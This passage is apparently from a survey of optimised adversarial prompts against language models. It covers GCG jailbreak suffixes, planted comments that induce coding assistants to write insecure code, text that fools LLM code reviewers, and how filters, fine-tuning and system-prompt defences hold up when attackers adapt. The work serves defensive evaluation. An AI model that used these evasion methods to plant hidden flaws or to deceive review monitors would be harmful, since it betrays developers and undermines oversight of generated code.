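Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot adds the suffix knowingly, so it can look like nonsense. They can see when it fails and try another. In Zou and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, one suffix worked on 47.4% of 388 harmful requests. Trying up to four suffixes on each request raised the rate to 86.6%. The user can also reword the request. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed, and GPT-3.5 then answered nearly all of them.

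A third party who plants a comment in published code can do none of this, and may never see the result. The comment also has to go unnoticed by people who read the code. HACKODE's comments average 33 tokens, or 3.44% of the prompt, which *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* presents as evidence that they are hard to notice. But the prompt also includes the developer's question, the assistant's instructions and the template. A programmer who opens the web page sees only the posted solution, where a comment full of meaningless symbols would stand out far more.

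A compromised editor extension adds its comment out of the developer's sight, but the developer could still notice if the assistant became slower. Jenko and colleagues therefore require INSEC to preserve the assistant's speed as well as its ability to write working code.

### GCG's results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two kinds of target. In one test, the model had to produce an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens, from a prompt made entirely of optimised tokens. In the other, it had to make a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. For that test they optimised either a separate suffix for each request or one suffix across a set of 25 requests, which they then tried on 100 new ones.

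| Model | Search | Exact string | Request with its own suffix | New request with the shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

They also tested suffixes optimised on open models against the closed models of the time. An attack counted as successful if any of several suffixes worked, and the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of the five models answered more than 8% of the requests. In early 2024, Geisler and colleagues still described GCG as the most effective attack on robust models.

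### Is insecure code the easier goal?

Yang and colleagues point out that TPIA doesn't have to work against a model's safety alignment, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This could make the attack easier. Suppose a chat model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.98 and the first token of an agreeing answer 0.001. A jailbreak would have to raise the probability of agreement relative to refusal by a factor of about 980 before greedy decoding chose it. In the earlier toy case, `literal_eval` had a probability of 0.55 and `eval` 0.40, so a factor of 1.4 would be enough to make greedy decoding choose `eval`.

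The 2023 results suggest that safety training makes the search harder. GCG made Vicuna-7B write 88% of the exact strings, but it made Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more safety training, write only 57%. The two models differ in other ways, so safety training may not account for the whole gap.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison also involves Llama 2. HACKODE found working comments for 77% of its programming problems on Llama2-7b, whereas GCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56% of requests in Zou and colleagues' test and 38% in Li, Guo and colleagues'. Both searches could run for up to 500 steps. If HACKODE also used the chat version, its higher rate fits the idea that insecure code is easier to elicit than a jailbreak. But HACKODE also optimised a longer text and started from text that already contained the flaw, which could also explain the difference.

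However, a target can be very improbable even when the model has no reason to refuse. HACKODE's prompt contains a correct solution, and a model that is copying it may give the correct operator a probability of 0.98 too. Some of the assistants' instructions also ask for code without vulnerabilities. TPIA's destructive command was hard to produce because it fits so few ordinary programs. On Mistral-7b, HACKODE succeeded on all 11 problems with array-indexing errors but on only one of the four with incorrect variables. Four problems are very few, but refusal can't explain the difference, because every request was permitted.

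An insecure-code attack also needs more specific output than a jailbreak. AutoPrompt got Vicuna-7B to attempt 95% of harmful requests but to write only 25% of the exact strings. Part of that gap probably arose because the prompts for exact strings contained no request indicating the subject. Still, an attacker who wants a particular flaw in a particular place has a target more like the exact strings. GCG adapted to code had an average success rate of 43.3% in Yang and colleagues' tests, well below the 84% and 98% for its shared jailbreak suffixes on new requests. The models differed, and the code version used 12 tokens instead of 20, so the gap doesn't measure the relative difficulty of the two goals. But the code result does show that a permitted request doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

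The requirement that most makes these attacks harder than jailbreaks is that the rest of the program must still work. A developer who has to repair broken code may remove the flaw in the process, whereas someone who jailbreaks a model can find even a clumsy answer useful and ask again for the missing parts. INSEC must also keep code working on ordinary requests. Jenko and colleagues found that its comments did less damage to working code on stronger models, so this requirement may become less of an obstacle as models improve.

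Getting a model to write insecure code is therefore probably easier than jailbreaking it for a tester who controls the whole prompt and picks cases where the secure and insecure versions are close in probability. A third party also has no refusal to overcome, but that may not make up for having to choose one text in advance, keep it inconspicuous and leave the program working. None of these studies tested both goals on the same model with the same search method and budget, so the size of the difference is unknown.

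### Requests for malicious software

A request for ransomware is a jailbreak if the model was trained to refuse it, even though the answer is code. The user in that case wants a harmful program and knows what it does, whereas the user in an insecure-code attack wants a harmless program and receives one with a hidden flaw. Yang and colleagues similarly class attempts to get malware from a model as attacks on its developer, whose product becomes unsafe, and their own attack as one on the user.

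Their destructive command deletes files, which is clearly malicious, but the victim asked only for an ordinary completion, so the output alone can't settle the question. A model with strong safety training might refuse to write such a line, so refusal could matter here. It would matter much less for a loop that runs one step too far, because that looks like a common mistake.

The distinction matters for reading the 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who ran GCG on harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' collection and on a set of "coding prompts". GPT-4o wrote the coding prompts when asked for 100 requests for harmful scripts, such as ransomware. In this study, working ransomware would count as a success even if it had no vulnerabilities, while a shop website with an SQL injection flaw would not. The study's success rates therefore don't measure how often an attack can introduce a vulnerability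 into a harmless program.

Tan and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Prefix matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". The stricter method has GPT-4o judge whether the answer is harmful. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Model | Safety prompts, prefix matching | Safety prompts, GPT-4o | Coding prompts, prefix matching | Coding prompts, GPT-4o |
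|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% | not used | 12.3% |

On the two smaller models, prefix matching gave rates 17 to 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did. An answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless, like the fitness tips from Qwen2.5. Prefix matching was no use on GPT-OSS-20B, because the model's reasoning rarely contains the standard refusal phrases even when it isn't complying.

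GPT-4o's judgement also has limits for code, since neither scoring method runs the scripts. In one published example, the prompt requests a script that deletes audit logs, and the answer opens with a function that connects to a placeholder address with a placeholder login. It may be right to count this as compliance, but that doesn't show that the script would work.

Tan and colleagues conclude that coding prompts are more vulnerable than safety prompts at every model size, and suggest that models recognise harmful intent less easily in code. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap is a clear 23.5 points on LLaMA-3.2-1B but only 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The smaller gap is about the size of the variation between runs, and scoring by prefix matching slightly reverses it. The coding prompts, which GPT-4o wrote, may also be milder than the older safety prompts. Results for the same prompts without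 a suffix would help to test this explanation, but the published rates for the two smaller models don't include them.

The study also attributes the falling success rates to model size, but the models' different developers and two other factors could also have contributed. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, so an opening that agrees to the request may have less influence on the rest of its response. The search was also short, and a larger model may need a longer one. It tested 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, about 8% of GCG's default.

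T-GCG had a smaller trial, on LLaMA-3.2-1B with safety prompts only. At the better of its two settings, its success rate was higher than plain GCG's by prefix matching and slightly lower by GPT-4o's judgement (37.8% against 39.9%), but both differences were within the variation between runs. At the other setting, which accepts worse candidates more often, the success rates were 66.9% by prefix matching and 31.8% by GPT-4o's judgement.

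### Tests on newer models

GCG has often had much lower success rates in reproductions on newer open models than in the original tests. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, GCG did little better than the requests alone. They warn that stopping their searches early may have lowered GCG's success rates.

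Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%. Even with a shared suffix, Zou and colleagues reported 84% on new requests, while Li, Guo and colleagues reported 26.68%. Different judges probably explain some of this gap. A lower rate on a newer model therefore doesn't show that the model is more robust unless the same team also tested the older model with the same judge.

The measured effect of these suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B varies with the test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports a suffix for this model that produced an average harmfulness score of 0.28 on requests that weren't used to find it, while Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found almost no effect. The two results may not conflict, because a harmfulness score isn't a success rate and the requests also differed.

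Better searches could raise the rates again. In *Claudini*'s comparison of methods, automatically tuning GCG's settings lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, although a lower loss doesn't always mean a more harmful answer. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breadth Beats Depth* that when a search for a shared suffix averages the loss over many requests, it can favour those that are already easy to jailbreak, much as the sum in the HACKODE example favoured a token that helped on only one input. Their method gives more weight to the difficult requests and runs several short searches before continuing the promising ones. They report higher success rates in less time for several GCG-based attacks.

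All these tests used open models, because the searches need gradients. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the latest models as better defended against GCG's suffixes, but only in a review of earlier work. If better refusal training is the reason, it may give little protection against insecure-code attacks, because the model is supposed to fulfil the developer's request.

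## Which defences hold up against optimised prompts?

Refusal can't help here, so a defence has to remove the attacker's text before the model reads it, make the model write secure code despite that text, or catch the flaw in the finished code.

A test overstates how well a defence works if the attacker can't adapt to it by running the search again with the defence in place. INSEC's developers allowed for this when they considered a filter that deletes everything outside ASCII (basic English letters, digits and punctuation). The filter would damage many of their optimised comments, which often contain emojis and letters from non-Latin alphabets. But a search restricted to ASCII found comments that were just as effective. They raised the insecure rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 17.1% to 73.1%, compared with 72.5% for unrestricted comments.

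### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so if a model gave every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. The filter is meant to catch odd-looking comments like those from TPIA and INSEC. It has little to detect in DeceptPrompt's ordinary English or in most of AdvPro's edits, which are normal code apart from the random names.

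Averaging the loss over a whole prompt can hide a short adversarial comment. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens with an average loss of 1, which gives a perplexity of about 2.7. Adding a five-token comment with an average loss of 10 raises the perplexity only to about 3.4. In a ten-token window that contains the comment and five ordinary tokens, the perplexity is about 245, so scoring short windows makes the comment much easier to detect. But legitimate code also contains improbable text, such as encoded data, test keys and comments in languages that are rare in the training data.

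The INSEC paper reports results for two thresholds. The one that best separated attacked prompts from clean ones caught over 89% of attacked prompts in new tasks, but it left the assistant with less than 30% of its original pass rate on ordinary problems. The other was high enough to let every ordinary problem through, and it caught no attacks.

The filter may work better than this result suggests. INSEC adds its comment to every request, and it is unclear from the description whether the ordinary problems also contained it. If they did, the filter was right to reject them, and an assistant that suddenly refused most requests would at least alert the developer. A threshold between the two might also have done better. But the attacker didn't adapt to the filter, and a search could favour comments with low perplexity.

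### Removing or damaging comments

Deleting every comment defeats any attack whose text is in a comment, whether the text is odd or fluent, but it also deletes the programmer's explanations of what the code should do. When INSEC's developers replaced the comments in ordinary programming problems with stubs, the models kept 89.6% of their pass rate. The developers consider that loss too high for most users, and it is about as large as the loss INSEC itself causes.

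The attacker can respond by moving the text out of comments. TPIA kept most of its success when Yang and colleagues put its text in variable assignments or printed strings. INSEC also works without a comment symbol, although it produces insecure code about 6% less often and breaks more working code. The filter would have to run on the provider's server, because a compromised editor extension could add its comment after a filter in the editor had finished.

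Yang and colleagues also tested a milder defence, which deletes some of the characters in the optimised text. They report that TPIA's success rate remained high even after they deleted half the characters, although they hadn't optimised the text to survive deletion. A real defender wouldn't know which comment contained the optimised text and would have to delete half the characters in every comment.

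They also looked for signs of the attack inside the model. They plotted CodeGemma-2b's internal representations of 1,640 code segments in two dimensions, and the segments with and without the optimised text overlapped almost completely. This is weak evidence that detection is impossible, because reducing a representation to two dimensions can hide a difference that a trained classifier would find.

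INSEC's developers suggest flagging any string that appears unusually often in a user's prompts, but they didn't test this. It could expose a compromised extension that adds the same comment to every request, provided the filter ignores licence notices and other harmless repetition. It wouldn't catch a comment that a third party planted in a single file. They also suggest blocking the repeated queries that INSEC's search needs, but this wouldn't stop a gradient search on an open model, which doesn't query the provider.

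### Normalising the program

Code normalisation rewrites a program in a standard form before the model reads it. It might give variables neutral names, delete unused assignments and write every loop the same way. This targets AdvPro, whose most effective edits were random names and aliases. It would also remove the misleading names in XOXO and NameTrap, which can look fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter.

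Normalising names also removes clues about what the code is for. If `user_input` becomes `var_3`, the model loses a hint that the value comes from an outsider and needs checking. Normalisation could therefore make some completions less secure even without an attack. Neither the TPIA nor the INSEC tests include normalisation.

In *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted the model itself to normalise each Python function, undoing suspicious edits before summarising the function in one word. The attack used gradients from a small 48-million-parameter model to rename variables, insert code that never runs and add pointless print statements. The team then tested the edited programs on larger models.

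The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer for programs it had originally summarised correctly.

| Defence | GPT-3.5, attacked | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-4, attacked | GPT-4, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Examples of attacked programs with correct answers | 30.2% | 6.4% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| Handwritten instruction to undo edits | 24.7% | 7.4% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
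| Instruction by GPT-4, based on examples | 10.5% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Instruction by GPT-4, given the types of edit | 6.1% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

With the instructions GPT-4 wrote, the models made about as many errors on clean programs as on attacked ones, so the attack had almost no remaining effect. The longer prompt probably caused most of the errors that were left.

These instructions did much worse against another attack, in which a language model wrote misleading print statements. With five such statements, GPT-4 was wrong 21.9% of the time without a defence and 22.2% with the instruction that had worked best before. The handwritten instruction cut the rate to 12.7%. The difference is hard to explain, because both instructions tell the model to remove print statements. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kinds of edit to expect. They didn't test attacks that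 adapt to the defence, or code generation, where a model that cleans up a file could delete something the developer needs.

### SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec

Some defences are meant to make secure code more likely whatever the prompt contains. SVEN uses the trained prefix described at the start. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on 465 security examples covering 23 CWEs and six programming languages, mixed with general instructions so that the model doesn't get worse at other tasks.

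PromSec revises the prompt without changing the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes code, and a static analyser checks it for weaknesses. If the analyser finds one, PromSec converts the code into graphs of its structure, and a separate neural network repairs the graphs. PromSec then derives a new prompt from the repaired code and repeats the process until the analyser finds no weaknesses or the process reaches its maximum number of rounds.

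In their January 2026 audit, Tessa and colleagues tested whether these methods still worked when the prompt changed. GPT-4o rewrote the comments according to fixed recipes, leaving the task and its tests the same. One recipe inverted security advice, so that a comment about validating inputs became an instruction to disable validation. Another turned comments into a student's informal questions. For PromSec, other recipes added dead code or misleading comments. The audit didn't use gradients or search for the most damaging rewrite, so its results don't show how well the methods would work against GCG or TPIA.

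The damage was modest on each method's own security test. Inverted advice lowered SVEN's rate of secure code from 93.7% to about 81% and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 80.6%. The student's questions lowered SVEN's rate by about nine points and SafeCoder's by three. These questions may be the fairer test, because a model that follows an inverted comment is arguably just following instructions. PromSec's rate rose from 88% to between 90% and 98%, but it was measured with Bandit, the kind of analyser that PromSec revises prompts to satisfy.

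The audit's other test used unit tests that check both function and security. The table divides the expected outputs into four groups.

| Method and prompt | Secure and working | Runs but fails a test | Doesn't run properly | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, original | 5.8% | 27.6% | 46.0% | 20.6% |
| SVEN, inverted advice | 1.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| SVEN, student's question | 2.1% | 21.3% | 32.1% | 44.5% |
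| SafeCoder, original | 3.0% | 33.4% | 37.0% | 26.6% |
| SafeCoder, inverted advice | 2.8% | 33.7% | 41.2% | 22.2% |
| SafeCoder, student's question | 1.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 54.3% |
| PromSec, original | 13.3% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 0% |
| PromSec, inverted advice | 3.1% | 26.1% | 70.8% | 0% |
| PromSec, student's question | 4.8% | 19.3% | 76.0% | 0% |

In every case, the share of secure, working code fell, but the share of code that ran and failed a test hardly rose. The rewrites mostly produced broken code or no code, which is bad for the developer but doesn't help an attacker who wants a hidden flaw in a working program.

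The abstract's range of 3% to 17% for secure and functional code comes from the inconsistent combined rule discussed earlier. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined rates are almost identical to the rates from GPT-4o's verdicts alone. The unit-test figures are more reliable, but they are low even without a rewrite. SVEN's figure falls from 5.8% to 1.3%, or from about 39 of 670 samples to 9.

Weak base models explain part of this. The two-billion-parameter model used with SVEN solves 14.0% of ordinary programming problems on the first try, and 11.7% with the secure prefix. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a separate benchmark on which 71.9% of SVEN's outputs were secure but only 29.1% were both secure and correct. The security score alone overstates how much usable code a developer gets.

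### Security instructions and SecureForge

One low-effort defence is to ask the model for secure code. Adding this request above INSEC's optimised comment lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate of insecure code from 76% to 62%. The rate without the attack was 22%, so the request removed about a quarter of the increase the attack caused. The comment was optimised without the request in place, so an attacker who included it during optimisation might recover the lost effectiveness.

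SecureForge, by Einstein and colleagues, looks for harmless prompts that lead a model to write vulnerable code, then uses them to improve the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before every request.

1. A language model turns CWE examples into ordinary programming tasks and removes any mention of attacks. The program keeps the tasks on which the target model writes code that Semgrep, a static analyser, flags.
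2. The program repeatedly rephrases each task. It always keeps a rephrasing that yields vulnerable code more often than the current version. A less effective one has a chance of being kept, so if the rate falls from 40% to 20%, the chance is one half. This gives the search more variety and produces about 80,000 prompts.
3. Another model reads Semgrep's findings and proposes changes to the system prompt. The program tests the candidates and develops the best ones further.

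The search needs only the model's outputs, so it works on closed models. Einstein and colleagues tested it on ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On new tasks, it reduced the rate of vulnerable code by up to 48% in relative terms, while the share of code that passed functional tests stayed about the same. On tasks from real sessions with coding agents, the share of code that worked and had no security findings rose by up to 13.5%.

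Of the defences that act on the model, SecureForge seems to lose the least working code. However, it uses Semgrep both to guide the search and to evaluate the result, so some of the gain may come from code that avoids triggering Semgrep's rules but is still insecure. The improvement also didn't extend to code injection or missing authentication. Einstein and colleagues give the average cost per model as $150, but their figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million come to $750.

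The tests used only harmless prompts. The system prompt might also help against an optimised comment, because it makes secure code more likely from the start. But an attacker could optimise the comment with the system prompt in place, and these results don't show how much protection would remain.

### Checking the code after the model writes it

Text optimised to influence a language model has no direct effect on checks of the finished code, because static analysers normally ignore comments and tests only run the program. To evade these checks, the attacker has to change the insecure code that the prompt is meant to produce.

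Getting insecure code past an analyser may not be difficult. TPIA and HACKODE let the attacker choose the target code, so the attacker could run several flawed snippets through a public analyser and pick one it misses. Analysers also miss some common flaws. In an example from *Position*, SVEN wrote code that loads an outsider's login token in an unsafe way. CodeQL missed the flaw because error-handling code stopped it from tracking where the data came from. Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the code.

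Running several tools therefore helps, but it produces more false alarms. The model can also use the findings to repair its code. In one of Einstein and colleagues' tests, Semgrep reported the faulty lines and the model tried again, up to 36 times. A few retries with SecureForge's prompt left fewer flawed programs than 30 retries with ordinary prompts. However, this method removes only the flaws that Semgrep can detect.

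Functional tests won't catch a flaw that leaves the program working, such as the one in Kimi-K3's archive importer. Security tests can catch such a flaw, but only if someone has anticipated it.

Review by a language model is more flexible, because it can take the code's purpose into account. But the reviewer is exposed to the same kind of attack as the model that wrote the code. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, used GCG to find text that makes a reviewer classify vulnerable C and C++ code as safe. They put the text in places such as comments and names, where it left the flaw intact.

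At least one version of the attack hid the large majority of the flaws that each of five of the six reviewers had previously caught. The sixth, GPT-5-mini, missed a little under half. Text optimised on an open model also misled closed models. In a comparison using comments, random text of the same length was far less effective than optimised text. Some reviewers were unreliable even without an attack, including GPT-5-mini, which flagged more than half of a set of harmless functions.

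If a second model reviews the generated code, an attacker would need text that misleads both the generator and the reviewer, which should be harder than misleading either alone. The developer can make this harder still by removing comments from the reviewer's copy, leaving the original file unchanged. In Sun and colleagues' tests, removing comments and compiler directives stopped every attack placed in them. Attacks through names and unreachable code still worked, and the reviewers also changed some of their verdicts on unmodified code.

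Sun and colleagues also retrained one reviewer on attacked examples, then ran the search again on the retrained model. Attacks through comments almost stopped working, but attacks through names became about twice as successful. At least one version of the attack could still hide nearly every flaw, and the reviewer caught fewer flaws in unmodified code than before. Testing only with the old attack text would have missed much of this.

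The table lists what each test allowed the attacker to do and what the defence cost.

| Defence | Did the attacker adapt? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-only filter | Yes, with no loss of success | Not measured |
| Perplexity filter | No | Over 70% of the pass rate at the threshold that caught most attacks |
| Comment removal | Yes, by moving the text | About 10% of the pass rate |
| Self-defence prompts | No | 4.6% to 10.3% of correct summaries |
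| SVEN | No, only fixed rewrites | First-try pass rate down from 14.0% to 11.7% |
| SafeCoder | No, only fixed rewrites | No comparison with the original model |
| PromSec | No, only fixed rewrites | No comparison, but 60% of outputs didn't run properly |
| SecureForge | No attack in the tests | Little or no change in functional tests |
| Retrained model reviewer | Yes, and it still hid nearly every flaw | Fewer flaws caught in unmodified code |
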